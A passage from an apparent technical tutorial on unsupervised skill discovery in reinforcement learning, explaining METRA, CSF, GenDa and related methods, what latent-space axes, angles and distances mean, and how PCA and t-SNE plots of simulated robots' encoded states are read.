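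- under z = (1, 0), the step earns 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.6;
- under z = (0, 1), it earns 0.3;
- under z = (−1, 0), it earns −0.6.

The unit vector in the direction of the movement, about (0.89, 0.45), earns the most from this step, 0.67. A skill at right angles to the movement earns zero.

If the Ant repeats the step 40 times, its encoded state moves by (24, 12), and under z = (1, 0) it earns a total reward of 24. Any other route between the same two latent points also earns 24, and a loop back to the start, such as shuffling back and forth on the spot, earns nothing overall. These totals are exact only if all steps count equally, but METRA's training multiplies the weight of rewards by 0.99 for each step into the future.

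The reward contains no direct penalty for drifting sideways. Under z = (1, 0), a displacement of (0.6, −0.7) earns 0.6, the same as (0.6, 0). Drifting lowers the reward only because the length of a step is limited. A full-length step along z earns 1, and a step of the same length that goes partly sideways earns less. Where the agent can't move the full length along z, drifting may not reduce its reward.

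The same geometry gives a rule for reaching a goal without further training. To get from the current state s to a goal state g, compute where the goal lies in the latent space relative to the agent and scale that vector to length one:

z = (φ(g) − φ(s)) / ‖φ(g) − φ(s)‖.

If the goal lies at an offset of (3, 4), dividing by the distance, 5, gives the skill (0.6, 0.8). If the Ant then moves and the offset becomes (3, 3), the skill changes to about (0.71, 0.71), which corrects the course. With a finite list of skills, METRA picks the code for the coordinate with the largest offset. For two-number skills, LSD also divides the offset by its length, but then multiplies the result by about 1.25, the average length of the skill vectors it trains on.

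Zheng and colleagues justify the rule on the grounds that, under their probabilistic model of skills, it returns the most likely skill for a movement from s to g. The rule still relies on the policy moving the encoded state in the commanded direction from wherever the agent is. Only rollouts can establish whether the policy does this.

### The three updates

METRA trains the encoder and the policy together. On the Ant, each cycle begins with eight rollouts, each under its own randomly drawn skill, and the program adds them to a store of past experience called a replay buffer. It then makes 50 rounds of updates on random batches of 256 transitions from the buffer. Three things change:

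1. The encoder φ changes so as to increase the average of (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z + λ·min(ε, 1 − ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖²).
2. The penalty weight λ changes so as to decrease the average of λ·min(ε, 1 − ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖²).
3. The policy π changes so as to earn more of the reward (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z, through a standard algorithm called soft actor-critic.

The weight λ starts at 30 and enforces the limit on step length. If one step in a batch has a squared length of 1.5, the encoder loses 0.5λ, because 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. A step with a squared length of 0.5 is 0.5 below the limit, but it gains only 0.001λ because ε caps the surplus at 0.001. If the average over the batch is negative, the second update raises λ, which increases the penalty. If all steps are within the limit, λ falls.

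The encoder and policy updates reinforce each other, amplifying chance movements from early in training. For example, the first rollouts under z = (1, 0) might drift slightly east. The encoder update then aligns eastward movement in latent space with (1, 0), and the policy update makes the Ant go further east under that skill. In another run, the same vector could produce southward movement.

### Why two numbers end up tracking position

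The Ant's encoder has only two latent dimensions, so it has to leave out most of the state. Each step can cover only a limited distance in latent space. Bending a knee fully takes a few steps, so knee angle can account for only a few units of latent distance. Crossing the floor takes many steps, so position can account for many units, and the encoder scores higher on its training objective by using its two dimensions for position.

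Park and colleagues show in a theorem that, under some simplifying assumptions, a linear and squared version of METRA is equivalent to principal component analysis (PCA) under temporal distance. This version keeps the directions in which states are the most steps apart, rather than the directions of greatest variance.

The assumptions are strong:

- The objective is the average of (φ(s_T)·z)², the square of the original quantity, and the skills come from a normal distribution.
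- Some map of the states into ordinary Euclidean space, possibly with many dimensions, reproduces every temporal distance exactly.
- The encoder is a linear function of that map, and the mapped states fill an ellipse (in more dimensions, an ellipsoid).
- The environment involves no chance, and the agent can reach every state within one rollout.

Suppose the ellipsoid extends 100 steps from its centre along one axis, 60 along the second and 5 along the third. These axes could stand for east–west position, north–south position and leg pose. PCA scores each axis by the square of its extent, which gives 10,000, 3,600 and 25. An encoder with two dimensions scores 13,600 if it keeps both position axes, but 10,025 if it replaces north–south position with leg pose. The best encoder therefore keeps position and discards leg pose.

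A point that can move in any direction at a fixed top speed satisfies the second assumption, because the time between two places is proportional to the straight-line distance. The Ant does not satisfy it, because its temporal distances can be asymmetric. METRA also uses a non-linear encoder. The theorem therefore applies to real robots only by analogy. The analogy is plausible, because the two coordinates tracked floor position both on the Ant and on a humanoid whose only input was camera images.

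### METRA's results in 2023–24

Park and colleagues compared METRA with DIAYN, DADS, CIC and LSD in five environments. The Ant and the half-cheetah received their states as numbers. A quadruped, a humanoid and a robot arm in a kitchen received only colour images of 64 by 64 pixels. The half-cheetah had 16 separate skills and the kitchen robot had 24, while the others had skill vectors of two or four numbers.

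To measure coverage, the researchers drew 48 random skills, ran each one, and counted the squares of floor the robot visited, or the stretches of track for the half-cheetah. In the kitchen, they counted how many of six tasks, such as opening the microwave, the robot completed. METRA outperformed the other methods, including LSD, in most environments. LSD learned to run from numerical input but, unlike METRA, failed with images, which is expected because it compares states by Euclidean distance.

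METRA also covered more ground in most environments than methods designed purely for exploration. That comparison counted every square visited at any time in training, which favours methods that keep changing their behaviour. The exploration methods still failed to cover the Ant's floor, probably because an Ant can try a practically endless number of new joint positions without going anywhere. With a second controller trained to choose among the finished skills, METRA's skills gave the best or nearly the best performance on five tasks, with four seeds.

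Measuring floor coverage favours a method that rewards long journeys, because a backflip on the spot adds nothing to the total. For the image-based robots, the researchers also added a colour gradient to the floor so that an agent could work out its location from the picture. These results are good evidence that METRA finds distant places, but weaker evidence that it finds many kinds of movement.

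### Does the Wasserstein distance explain the success?

The argument by which Zheng and colleagues bring METRA back under mutual information treats the encoder and the policy separately.

For the encoder, they observe that METRA has a single penalty weight λ for all pairs of states, although a limit on every pair would formally need a weight for each. They conclude that METRA really limits only the average squared step length:

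E[‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖²] ≤ 1.

They then compare this with contrastive learning, the kind of training that CIC uses. A contrastive lower bound on the mutual information between transitions and skills is

I(S,S′;Z) ≥ E[(φ(s′) − φ(s))·z] − E[log E_z′ exp((φ(s′) − φ(s))·z′)],

where z′ is a randomly drawn skill. The first term is METRA's own objective. The second penalises displacements that also match random skills. For skills spread evenly over a unit sphere in d dimensions, this penalty is approximately ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖² / 2d when displacements are short. A weighted penalty on squared length is also what METRA uses, so the two training objectives are approximately the same for a suitable λ.

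The approximation is accurate at the lengths that matter. In two dimensions, the exact penalty for a displacement of length 1 is 0.236, and the formula gives 0.25. Zheng and colleagues fitted a line to the two quantities in data from a trained Ant and found a slope of 0.23, close to the predicted 0.25.

The step from a limit on every pair to a limit on the average is less secure. Zheng and colleagues leave out the cap ε because its value, 0.001, is very small. But the cap is small so that short steps cannot make up for long ones. Two steps with squared lengths of 0.5 and 1.5 satisfy the averaged limit exactly. In METRA's update, they contribute 0.001 and −0.5, so λ rises until the long step shrinks. With the cap, this single weight comes close to enforcing the limit on every pair. However, Zheng and colleagues infer from a trained encoder's step lengths that some pairs exceed the limit, so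 in practice METRA may lie between limiting every pair and limiting the average.

Their experiments give more direct evidence on whether the difference matters. When they replaced METRA's encoder objective with the contrastive one and changed nothing else, the Ant's coverage stayed the same. So, at least on the Ant, an agent needs neither the Wasserstein measure nor the hard limit on steps.

For the policy, mutual information needs more help. METRA rewards the agent with the first term of the bound alone, and the second is the one that Zheng and colleagues had to leave out before the Ant learned skills. They call it an anti-exploration term, and show that the reward without it is approximately a lower bound on a difference between two quantities:

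I(S,S′;Z) − I(S,S′; φ(S′) − φ(S)).

This has the form of an information bottleneck, an objective that keeps information about one thing while discarding information about another. The displacement should contain information about the skill and as little else as possible about the transition. The proof relies on several approximations, and the result partly supports the opposing view, since maximising mutual information alone was not enough.

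### Contrastive Successor Features

The analysis led Zheng and colleagues to a simpler algorithm, Contrastive Successor Features (CSF). It collects rollouts as METRA does and then repeats three updates.

The first update trains the encoder to increase the contrastive bound, with the second term multiplied by a factor ξ of 5. The other 256 skills in the batch serve as the random ones, so no extra sampling is needed. The second update trains a network to predict successor features, which are the total future latent displacement, with later steps counting for less. Since the reward is a displacement multiplied by z, the expected future reward is this predicted total multiplied by z. If the network predicts (30, 5) for an action, that action is worth 30 under z = (1, 0). The third update makes the policy more likely to choose high-value actions. CSF has no λ to adjust, which removes three settings,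 but ξ adds one.

The factor ξ complicates the claim that CSF succeeds because it maximises mutual information. With ξ = 1 the encoder's objective is the bound on mutual information itself, and with ξ = 5 it is a looser bound. Yet coverage on the Ant was better with ξ at 2, 5 and 10 than at 1 or below.

The bound on mutual information remains valid for many ways of scoring how well a transition matches a skill. In an ablation, Zheng and colleagues replaced the inner product (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z with three alternatives: a single network that takes both states and multiplies its output by z, and two distance-based scores, a Gaussian and a Laplacian kernel. All three were "catastrophic for performance" on the Ant. This also suggests that mutual information isn't the whole explanation, because if it were, a flexible network should have done reasonably well.

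Zheng and colleagues suggest that the inner product works because it compares the skill with a change of state rather than with a state. But the single network also receives both states, and it failed. Another reason may be that only differences of φ telescope. A network that takes two states together can assign a large vector to a step forward and another to the step back, so an agent could collect reward by moving back and forth between two states. Using φ(s′) − φ(s) prevents this because the vectors for the two steps cancel.

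Zheng and colleagues compared their algorithm, CSF, with METRA on METRA's five environments and a second robot-arm task called Robobin, using ten seeds. Coverage was about the same in four of the six environments, but CSF did much better on Robobin and worse on the quadruped. When a second controller chose the skills, CSF was better at guiding the Ant through a series of goals and worse at guiding the quadruped to a single goal. Both methods were sensitive to the number of dimensions in the skill vector, CSF more so. Neither worked consistently in a game of rooms and corridors whose layout changed between episodes.

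Direction in a latent-space plot means the same thing for METRA and CSF, but length does not. METRA limits each step to one unit of latent distance, while CSF has no such limit, so its units have no fixed relation to time.

### The directional objective in 2026

GenDa, the method in *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL*, keeps METRA's objective, reward and limit on adjacent states. Its changes address two weaknesses in how METRA uses them.

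The first concerns old data, which METRA reuses many times. It stores each rollout with the skill vector that the agent received at the time, but φ and the policy keep changing. The 2026 paper shows that METRA produces quite different trajectories from the same skill vector at different stages of training, so the buffer pairs that vector with several incompatible behaviours.

GenDa replaces the old label with the direction in which the rollout went, according to a slowly updated copy of the current encoder:

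z_new = (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)) / ‖φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)‖.

Suppose an old rollout used skill z = (0, 1), and the current encoder gives it a total displacement of (3, 4). Its total reward under the old label is 4. GenDa relabels the rollout with the direction of its displacement, (0.6, 0.8), which raises the reward to 5. GenDa trains the policy on a mix of these new labels, the original ones, and the directions of shorter stretches within the same rollout.

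Relabelling makes every rollout match its label by construction, so the encoder could map all rollouts to the same direction and still satisfy the objective. To prevent this, GenDa adds a penalty when rollouts in a batch point in similar directions, which spreads them around the sphere. METRA spreads them by drawing skills at random.

The second weakness is that the policy receives the agent's absolute position. METRA's Ant always starts at the centre of the floor in training, and when it started elsewhere, the same skill vector no longer produced the same path. GenDa therefore trains a second encoder to keep what φ leaves out. It also trains a decoder to reconstruct the full state from both encoders' outputs. Since φ already supplies the position, this training pushes the second encoder to supply the rest, such as the pose of the legs. The policy receives only the second encoder's output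 and the skill vector.

GenDa had better coverage than METRA, CSF, DIAYN and CIC in every environment tested, with four seeds per environment. These environments included a simulated dog and a simulated fish, on which the other methods failed to learn meaningful skills. GenDa's policy acts mainly on information that φ omits, so a plot of the latent space, which shows the output of φ, leaves out most of what the policy uses.

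## What axes, angles and distances in the latent space mean

In a plot of the state latent space, position along an axis might stand for a quantity such as speed. The angle between two paths might show how different the behaviours are, and the distance between two points might show how long the agent needs to get from one to the other. In METRA and related methods, the training objective gives some support to these interpretations of angles and distances, but none to the interpretation of axes.

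### Why the axes have no fixed meaning

Suppose METRA has trained an Ant that runs east under z = (1, 0) and north under z = (0, 1). If we rotate every encoder output anticlockwise by 90 degrees, eastward movement points along (0, 1) in the latent space instead of (1, 0). If we also rotate the skill vectors, so that the policy responds to (0, 1) as it used to respond to (1, 0), the Ant still runs in the same directions and earns the same reward. But the horizontal axis, which used to show how far east the Ant was, now shows how far south it is.

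The same holds for any rotation R in any number of dimensions. Replace φ(s) with Rφ(s), and let the new policy respond to Rz as the old one responded to z. Each step then earns

(Rφ(s′) − Rφ(s))·(Rz) = (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z,

because turning two vectors together does not change their inner product. Rotation does not change lengths either, so every step that met METRA's limit still meets it. If training draws skills uniformly from a sphere, it draws Rz as often as z. The rotated encoder and policy therefore score exactly as well as the originals. Mirror images do too, and so does a shifted copy of φ, because the reward depends only on differences. CSF has the same symmetry, since its extra term averages over skills from the same sphere.

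Axis 1 can correspond to speed in one trained encoder, and anyone with rollouts can check whether it does. But the rotation of the latent space varies by chance between runs, so another run of the same program might spread speed over both axes. Comparing plots from two runs therefore requires rotating one to fit the other first. The plots may still differ after that, because two runs can also reach different solutions.

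A finite list of skills rules out most rotations, because they would turn the codes, such as the 16 that METRA uses for the half-cheetah, into vectors that are not on the list. But two skills can swap codes without changing the score, as in DIAYN, so "skill 7 is the backflip" also applies only to a single training run.

### What relative angles show

Rotating the latent space doesn't change the angle between two skills or between two latent displacements. The angle between two skills also determines how much reward a step along one skill vector receives under the other skill. For a full-length step, the reward is the cosine of the angle, which is 0.98 at 10 degrees and 0.5 at 60.

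An angle in the latent space describes movement as φ encodes it, which can differ from the heading on the floor. Suppose φ maps a metre east to 10 units and a metre north to only 5. A run at 45 degrees north of east then appears in the plot at about 27 degrees. A wide angle between two skills also does not imply different gaits, since an Ant can trot the same way in opposite directions.

### When the latent space is a linear copy of the state

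In some conditions, the coordinates contain the whole state in a simple form, even though no single axis has a fixed meaning. Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, prove for CSF that the learned representation can be a linear copy of the true state, φ(o) = A·s. Here o is what the agent observes, either the state itself or a camera image, and A is one fixed matrix for all states. To their knowledge, this is the first such guarantee in reinforcement learning. It requires six assumptions:

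1. The skill vectors have length one, and the differences between them span every direction of the state space. With d dimensions, this takes at least d + 1 skills.
2. Every step changes the true state by a vector of length one. Under skill z, these changes scatter around z, with probability proportional to exp(κ z·(s′ − s)). A larger κ means less scatter.
3. Averaged over all skills, the changes point in every direction equally often.
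4. An ideal observer can tell from a change of state which skill produced it. Reizinger and colleagues show that a policy acting completely at random fails this condition, because its actions do not depend on the skill.
5. The encoder has as many outputs as the state has dimensions, the network scores skills with the inner product (φ(o′) − φ(o))·z, and training reaches the best possible value of the contrastive objective.
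6. Different states always produce different observations.

The proof compares the probabilities of two skills, zᵢ and zⱼ, after the same change of state. At the best possible value of the objective, the network's probabilities equal the true ones. By assumption 2 and Bayes' rule, the logarithm of the true ratio is κ(zᵢ − zⱼ)·(s′ − s). The logarithm of the network's ratio is (zᵢ − zⱼ)·(φ(o′) − φ(o)). Therefore

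(zᵢ − zⱼ)·(φ(o′) − φ(o)) = κ(zᵢ − zⱼ)·(s′ − s)

for every pair of skills. Each pair supplies one linear equation, and by assumption 1 there are enough independent equations to determine φ(o′) − φ(o) completely. It must then be a linear function of s′ − s. The same matrix applies to every step, so the result extends from changes to the states themselves, apart from a constant shift that cancels in every difference.

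As written, the equations make A equal to κ times the identity matrix, because assumption 2 already aligns each skill vector with the change it produces in the true state. This seems to contradict the rotation argument, but a real policy could just as well link z to a rotated direction, and A would then contain that rotation. Reizinger and colleagues allow a general matrix because the theorem they adapt comes from work on classification, where the network also learns the vectors that represent the classes.

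### Which assumptions real training breaks

Several of these assumptions fail in real training. When an Ant stands still, its state hardly changes, so not all steps have length one. The changes in state also cannot point equally in all 29 directions, because the torso's change of position depends on its velocity.

To support assumptions 2 and 3, Reizinger and colleagues cite Zheng and colleagues, who took measurements from a trained encoder and found the expected distributions. But those measurements are of displacements in φ's output, while the assumptions are about the true state. Assumptions 2 and 4 also conflict if taken strictly, because the scatter in assumption 2 gives every skill some chance of producing any change.

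Assumption 5 requires perfect training, which nobody can verify for a neural network. Reizinger and colleagues also adjusted ξ, which multiplies the second term of CSF's objective, in their experiments, but the step from the best possible value to the true probabilities holds only for ξ = 1. Camera images can break assumption 6, because a single picture does not show how fast a leg is moving.

A theorem can be useful even when its assumptions hold only roughly, so the experiments matter more here. Reizinger and colleagues gave the encoder one output for each number in the simulator's state, or 29 for the Ant. After training, they fitted the best linear map from φ(o) to the true state and measured the fit with R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 if the map predicts no better than always guessing the average state.

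When the encoder received the state directly, the fit was strong for both φ and its change over one step on the half-cheetah, the Ant and a quadruped. When the quadruped's encoder received images, the fit was still good for φ but only moderate for its change over one step. An error that is small compared with the whole range of states can be large compared with one step, and CSF's reward depends on single steps.

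A high R² is less impressive when the encoder receives the state itself, because the encoder could score perfectly by copying its input. Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that copying need not be the best solution for CSF's objective. They also added skip connections, which make copying easier by carrying the input past some of the encoder's layers. Moreover, R² is a single score for 29 numbers. If it pools their variance and position accounts for most of it, an encoder could lose the leg pose and still score well.

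Two further experiments on the Ant provided less of what the theorem requires. One replaced the fresh random skills of normal training with a small fixed set, and both R² and floor coverage fell. The encoder was otherwise the same, which suggests that the skip connections alone do not produce the high scores. The theorem predicts a failure with fewer than 30 skills, but R² could also have fallen simply because an Ant that covers less ground supplies less varied data.

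In the other experiment, the encoder's output had fewer dimensions than the state. The encoder no longer captured changes of state linearly, but CSF's skills still did well on a new task without further training. A small latent space can therefore be useful for control even if it represents the state poorly. Most published plots of the Ant's latent space have two dimensions, and the theorem does not apply to them.

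Where it does apply, a linear copy preserves less than a rotation does. Suppose A leaves (1, 0) unchanged but maps (0, 1) to (1, 1). These two directions are at right angles in the true state but 45 degrees apart in the latent space. The table shows which readings remain valid in each case, assuming A is invertible.

| Feature of the latent space | The same in every rotated copy? | The same in the true state, if φ is a linear copy of it? |
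|---|---|---|
| Coordinate on axis 1 | No | No |
| Angle between two movements | Yes | No |
| Ratio of two distances | Yes | Only for parallel movements |
| Straightness of a path | Yes | Yes |
| Halfway point between two states | Yes | Yes |

Someone who has the true states can recover named quantities by fitting the linear map, as Reizinger and colleagues did. For example, height might equal 0.3 times one latent coordinate minus 0.8 times another. Height then corresponds to a direction in the latent space that may not line up with any axis of the plot.

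### Latent distance as a lower bound on time

METRA limits the latent distance between adjacent states to 1, and Park and colleagues prove that this makes latent distance a lower bound on temporal distance. Let k be the smallest number of steps from state u to state v, and let u = s₀, s₁, …, s_k = v be the states along a shortest route. By the triangle inequality, a straight line is never longer than a route through intermediate points, so

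‖φ(v) − φ(u)‖ ≤ ‖φ(s₁) − φ(s₀)‖ + … + ‖φ(s_k) − φ(s_{k−1})‖ ≤ k.

If two points in a plot lie 24 units apart, the Ant needs at least 24 steps, or 1.2 seconds, to get from one state to the other. If no route exists between two states, the temporal distance is infinite and the bound holds trivially.

The bound gives no maximum number of steps between two states. An encoder that maps every state to the same point satisfies the bound, because every latent distance is zero. METRA's reward counters this by encouraging long journeys in the latent space, but only in the directions that the encoder uses. Two leg poses at the same spot can nearly overlap in a two-dimensional plot even if the Ant needs many steps to change from one to the other. Points far apart in the latent space are far apart in time, but points close together may be close in time or may differ in something φ omits.

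In some environments, the number of steps between places cannot be matched exactly by straight-line distances in a latent space. For example, if three corridors, each 10 steps long, meet at a junction, the ends of any two are 20 steps apart. A plot that showed these distances correctly would have to put every pair of ends on directly opposite sides of the junction, which is impossible for three ends in any number of dimensions. Spacing the ends evenly, 120 degrees apart, puts each pair about 17.3 units apart instead of 20. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some environments have no exact embedding of this kind.

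### Falling over and other one-way moves

Latent distance is the same in both directions, but temporal distance need not be. In the earlier example of an Ant that needs 40 steps to go from standing to lying on its back and 90 to get up again, the latent distance can be at most 40. Park and colleagues note this limitation, which they write as

‖φ(s₁) − φ(s₂)‖ ≤ min(d(s₁, s₂), d(s₂, s₁)),

where d is the temporal distance. If the Ant cannot get up at all, the limit is still 40. The plot then shows two points a moderate distance apart, with a path between them that the Ant can follow in only one direction. A state just before an irreversible fall can lie within one unit of a state just after it.

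Park and colleagues consider this less of a problem in their test environments, where the agent can undo most movements about as easily as it makes them. For other environments, they suggest replacing Euclidean distance with a quasimetric, a distance that can depend on the direction of travel.

### When the limit holds only on average

The proof works only if the limit holds for every step along a shortest route, but measurements by Zheng and colleagues suggest that it holds only on average in METRA.

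Suppose that nine steps have a squared latent length of 0.5 and a tenth has 5.5. The average is 1, but the two states joined by the tenth step lie about 2.3 units apart in the plot. METRA caps the credit for short steps, which makes it harder for them to offset a long one, but individual long steps are still possible. If a route contains several of them, the latent distance can exceed the number of steps, so the plot no longer guarantees a minimum time for any particular pair of states.

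The stored experience also contains only transitions that the agent has tried. Suppose an Ant always takes 60 steps to walk round a low ledge that it could climb over in 5. Because the climb is not in the data, training never penalises the encoder for placing the two sides too far apart, and it may place them 50 units apart. The distance then reflects the routes in the data and is ten times the true minimum. Even a perfect average over the stored transitions would not reveal this error.

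### Distances that follow detours round walls

An encoder can also learn temporal distance more directly. TempDATA (Lee and Kwon, 2025, *Temporal Distance-aware Transition Augmentation for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*) learns from a fixed dataset of past trajectories, such as those of an Ant in a maze. It uses the latent space to generate extra training data rather than to discover skills.

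METRA sets an upper limit on latent distance and relies on its reward to stretch the space. TempDATA instead trains the latent distance from a state to a goal to equal one step plus the distance from the next state to that goal. The dataset contains many continuations from similar states, and the loss gives more weight to the shorter ones, so the estimate moves towards the shortest route the data support. Another loss term penalises consecutive states that lie more than one unit apart, and a decoder has to reconstruct the original state from φ's output.

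Lee and Kwon divided a maze floor into cells and coloured each cell by its latent distance to a goal, with one heatmap for each of four goals. The bands of equal colour bend round the walls, so a cell near the goal but behind a wall is far from it in latent space. Lee and Kwon say the bands closely match shortest-path travel times for all four goals, but they judge this by eye and do not report a correlation between latent distances and measured step counts.

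In the largest maze, the method got the Ant to its goal in 53 per cent of trials with one dataset and 35 per cent with another, compared with at most 9 per cent for the rival methods that also learn a model of the environment. This is only indirect evidence that the distances are useful, because the methods differ in other ways too.

These heatmaps are easier to check than a plot of latent points, because they show the distances on the floor plan, where a reader can see the walls. The colours are not exact step counts, though, because TempDATA's formula multiplies the remaining distance by a discount factor γ at each step, which compresses long journeys. With γ = 0.99, 100 steps would count as about 63. The distances are also symmetric, and Lee and Kwon ask why methods should stick to symmetric distances when many tasks are not symmetric in time.

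### Axes that people choose in advance

If training does not give the axes a meaning, a designer can build one in. DUSDi (Hu and colleagues, 2024) splits both the state and the skill vector into parts called factors. DIAYN's reward trains each part of the skill vector to control one part of the state, and a penalty discourages entanglement between the parts. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (Cathomen, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) extends this to a real four-legged robot and lets the designer choose DIAYN or METRA for each factor. For example, one part of the skill vector might control position through METRA and another the rate of turning through DIAYN. The policy receives both parts, along with weights that set their importance.

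The designer knows that the first two skill coordinates concern position, because their reward depends only on position, but METRA can still rotate them. Cathomen and colleagues add a symmetry rule that restricts this rotation further. They also train on the mirror image of every recorded movement, with the matching skill coordinate flipped. Only rotations by 0 or 180 degrees are compatible with this rule, so exact symmetry would align the axes with forwards–backwards and left–right, leaving only their signs undetermined. In practice, the networks learned the symmetry approximately. The skills became more evenly arranged, but factors trained with METRA often scored lower.

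The table compares methods to show the benefits and limits of a readable axis. Diversity is the spread of the robot's behaviour across skills, and "goals reached" comes from a navigation task in which a second controller chose the skills. The DUSDi results are for Cathomen and colleagues' own version, which adds rewards for stable behaviour.

| Method | Diversity of position | Diversity of turning | Goals reached |
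|---|---|---|---|
| DIAYN, one undivided skill vector | 0.39 | 1.07 | 3% |
| METRA, one undivided skill vector | 9.83 | 0.21 | 30% |
| DUSDi (DIAYN for both factors) | 1.36 | 1.81 | 4% |
| METRA for both factors | 8.84 | 0.27 | 9% |
| METRA for position, DIAYN for turning | 8.78 | 1.03 | 80% |

Cathomen and colleagues conclude that the mixed method outperforms the others. It has the best balance and by far the best navigation, although it does not score highest on either measure of diversity. DUSDi's skill vector has the same two named parts as the mixed method's but was almost useless for navigation, so clearly labelled parts are not enough to make a skill useful.

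The best evidence that the labels are accurate is a test that checked them against the real robot's behaviour. An operator set the components of the skill vector by hand, and the robot walked, pitched, ducked and turned accordingly, including in combinations such as walking while pitching.

The match was still imperfect. In simulation, Cathomen and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of 0.68 for the position factor, equivalent to an angle of 47 degrees, where a perfect match would be 1. Without an extra reward for a stable posture, the similarity was only 0.27. They also found that a robot trained with one fixed skill per episode tended to ignore later changes to the skill vector, so they changed skills during training. A factor's label describes only what that factor rewards, not what the rest of the body does.

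### Guidance from labelled states and named behaviours

Another approach marks regions of the latent space as good or bad without changing the axes. *COLLIE* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2026) starts from METRA and uses labels on short stretches of behaviour, usually 40 stretches of 20 states each. Each stretch is labelled bad (0), neutral (1) or good (2). For any other state, COLLIE measures the latent distance to the nearest labelled state of each kind, then averages the three label values, giving nearer labels more weight. If the nearest bad, neutral and good states are 3, 1 and 2 units away, the weights are 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, and the state's value is about 1.15. COLLIE multiplies METRA's reward by this value, so movement through good regions earns more.

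On a task where the Ant should explore only to the north, Luan and colleagues counted each safe square of floor as +1 and each unsafe one as −1. COLLIE scored 1,333, while METRA, which had no guidance, scored −1,426. A version with a hand-written value for each state scored 1,381. The labels came from a program that applied the task's rules, not from people. When Luan and colleagues replaced METRA's temporal limit with Euclidean distance between raw states, COLLIE's score fell to 658. Part of that drop may be because a Euclidean limit changes how the Ant explores.

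Luan and colleagues call the latent space "semantically coherent", meaning that nearby points stand for states that people find similarly desirable. Their training enforces only that states close in time lie close together, so two nearby points may still be far apart in time. They give the example of a standing robot and a fallen one at the same place, which may be close in Euclidean distance. But if φ depends only on floor position, it maps both to the same point, and no label can separate them.

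COLLIE did somewhat better than METRA at covering ground without flipping the half-cheetah over (216 against 187), so the guidance can improve aspects of behaviour other than location. Coloured regions in a plot are easier to understand than bare points, but the colours are accurate only where φ preserves the information the labels depend on. The axes are still arbitrary, because rotating the latent space does not change the distances from which COLLIE computes its values.

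People can also name behaviours directly. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026) presents SRSD, a method in which a person watches short stretches of behaviour and labels each with a category such as running or jumping, or as irrelevant. A network learns to predict these labels. The last entries of the skill vector are a one-hot code for one of the named behaviours, and the other entries have no assigned meaning. SRSD rewards the policy when the network's predicted label matches the code, and uses other rewards to encourage exploration and variety.

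Hussonnois and colleagues tested the codes in a simple environment where a point moves around a circular room and each named behaviour means going to one sector. They drew 1,000 skills and checked how many ended in a relevant sector and how well the skills covered each one. With up to 16 sectors, naming worked better than asking a person which of two behaviours they prefer, and the preference method became clearly worse from four sectors upwards. The researchers knew the true sectors, so this is direct evidence that the reserved entries can match behaviour more closely as well as being easier to read.

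On simulated robots, SRSD was on average more likely than not to outperform each rival on a randomly chosen task, though its lead over the preference method was uncertain when the skills had no further training. The evidence about labels is weaker for these robots, because a program supplied up to 1,400 labels based on the rewards of the benchmark's tasks, and the researchers then scored the skills on the same tasks. In a small trial, members of the research team gave 400 labels for the circular room in about 20 minutes. The resulting skills looked similar to those from simulated labels, but the people and the program disagreed on 30 per cent of the labels. Hussonnois and colleagues attribute this partly to trajectories that ended close to a sector but outside it. A named entry can therefore match one labeller's idea of the behaviour and still mislead a reader who would place the boundary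 elsewhere.

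## How projections are drawn and read as explanations

Most latent spaces have no built-in labels, so after training, researchers plot the space, compare the plot with videos of the agent, and name the patterns they find. Five procedures are common, and they differ in what a mark on the plot represents and therefore in which claims the plot can support.

| Procedure | What one mark represents | Claim it usually supports |
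|---|---|---|
| Draw φ(s) along rollouts, coloured by skill | The encoded state at one step (state latent space) | Different skills lead to different outcomes |
| Reduce skill vectors to two dimensions | One skill vector (skill space) | The agent has many different skills |
| Reduce activations to two dimensions | The policy network's response at one step (activation space) | The policy treats these situations alike |
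| Cluster trajectories | One rollout, or a stretch of one, in whichever space the researchers use | The agent has a few distinct modes of behaviour |
| Change z gradually | One rollout for each value of z (skill space, with behaviour on video) | Nearby skills produce similar behaviour |

### Encoded rollouts in colour

A plot of encoded rollouts from a METRA-trained Ant uses a set of skills, for example 48 evenly spaced directions on the circle. The robot starts each episode in the same state and follows one skill throughout, while φ(s) is recorded at every step. Each rollout is drawn as a line, coloured by the angle of its skill vector so that neighbouring skills have similar hues. If the lines fan out from the start with the colours in order, the encoded state moves roughly in the direction of the skill vector.

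Drawing several runs of each skill, rather than a single line, helps show how much the outcome varies by chance. A second panel can show the same rollouts in the robot's real x and y coordinates, in the same colours, so that a reader can check whether a straight ray in the latent space is also a straight path on the floor.

If φ has more than two outputs, PCA can project each point onto the two directions of greatest variance. This projection never increases distances, so dots that are far apart in the plot are at least that far apart in the latent space. Dots that coincide may still differ in a direction the plot omits. If the two plotted directions account for 40 per cent of the variance, the plot omits the other 60 per cent.

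Researchers also draw such plots outside skill discovery. In *Scaling World-Model Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Policy Optimization*, Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained controllers together with a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the next encoded state and the reward. They report that the plotted trajectories have a structure that fits physical intuition. They also use a plot to explain why their agent did less well than hoped on a hopping task after pre-training, which they attribute to a severe shift in the distribution of encoded states. Both readings are plausible, but a fit with intuition is weak evidence unless somebody has specified beforehand what a bad fit would look like, and a shift that accompanies one poor result may not have caused it.

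### How t-SNE chooses positions

PCA applies one linear formula to all points. t-SNE instead moves dots around the page until points that are near neighbours in the original space are near neighbours in the plot:

1. For each point xᵢ, it converts the distances to all other points into probabilities that add up to 1:
 p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²).
 The width σᵢ varies from point to point. t-SNE sets it so that each point has about the same effective number of neighbours, often 30. This number is called the perplexity.
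2. It gives each point a dot yᵢ on the page, often at a random position. It then computes a probability qᵢⱼ for each pair of dots in proportion to 1 / (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²).
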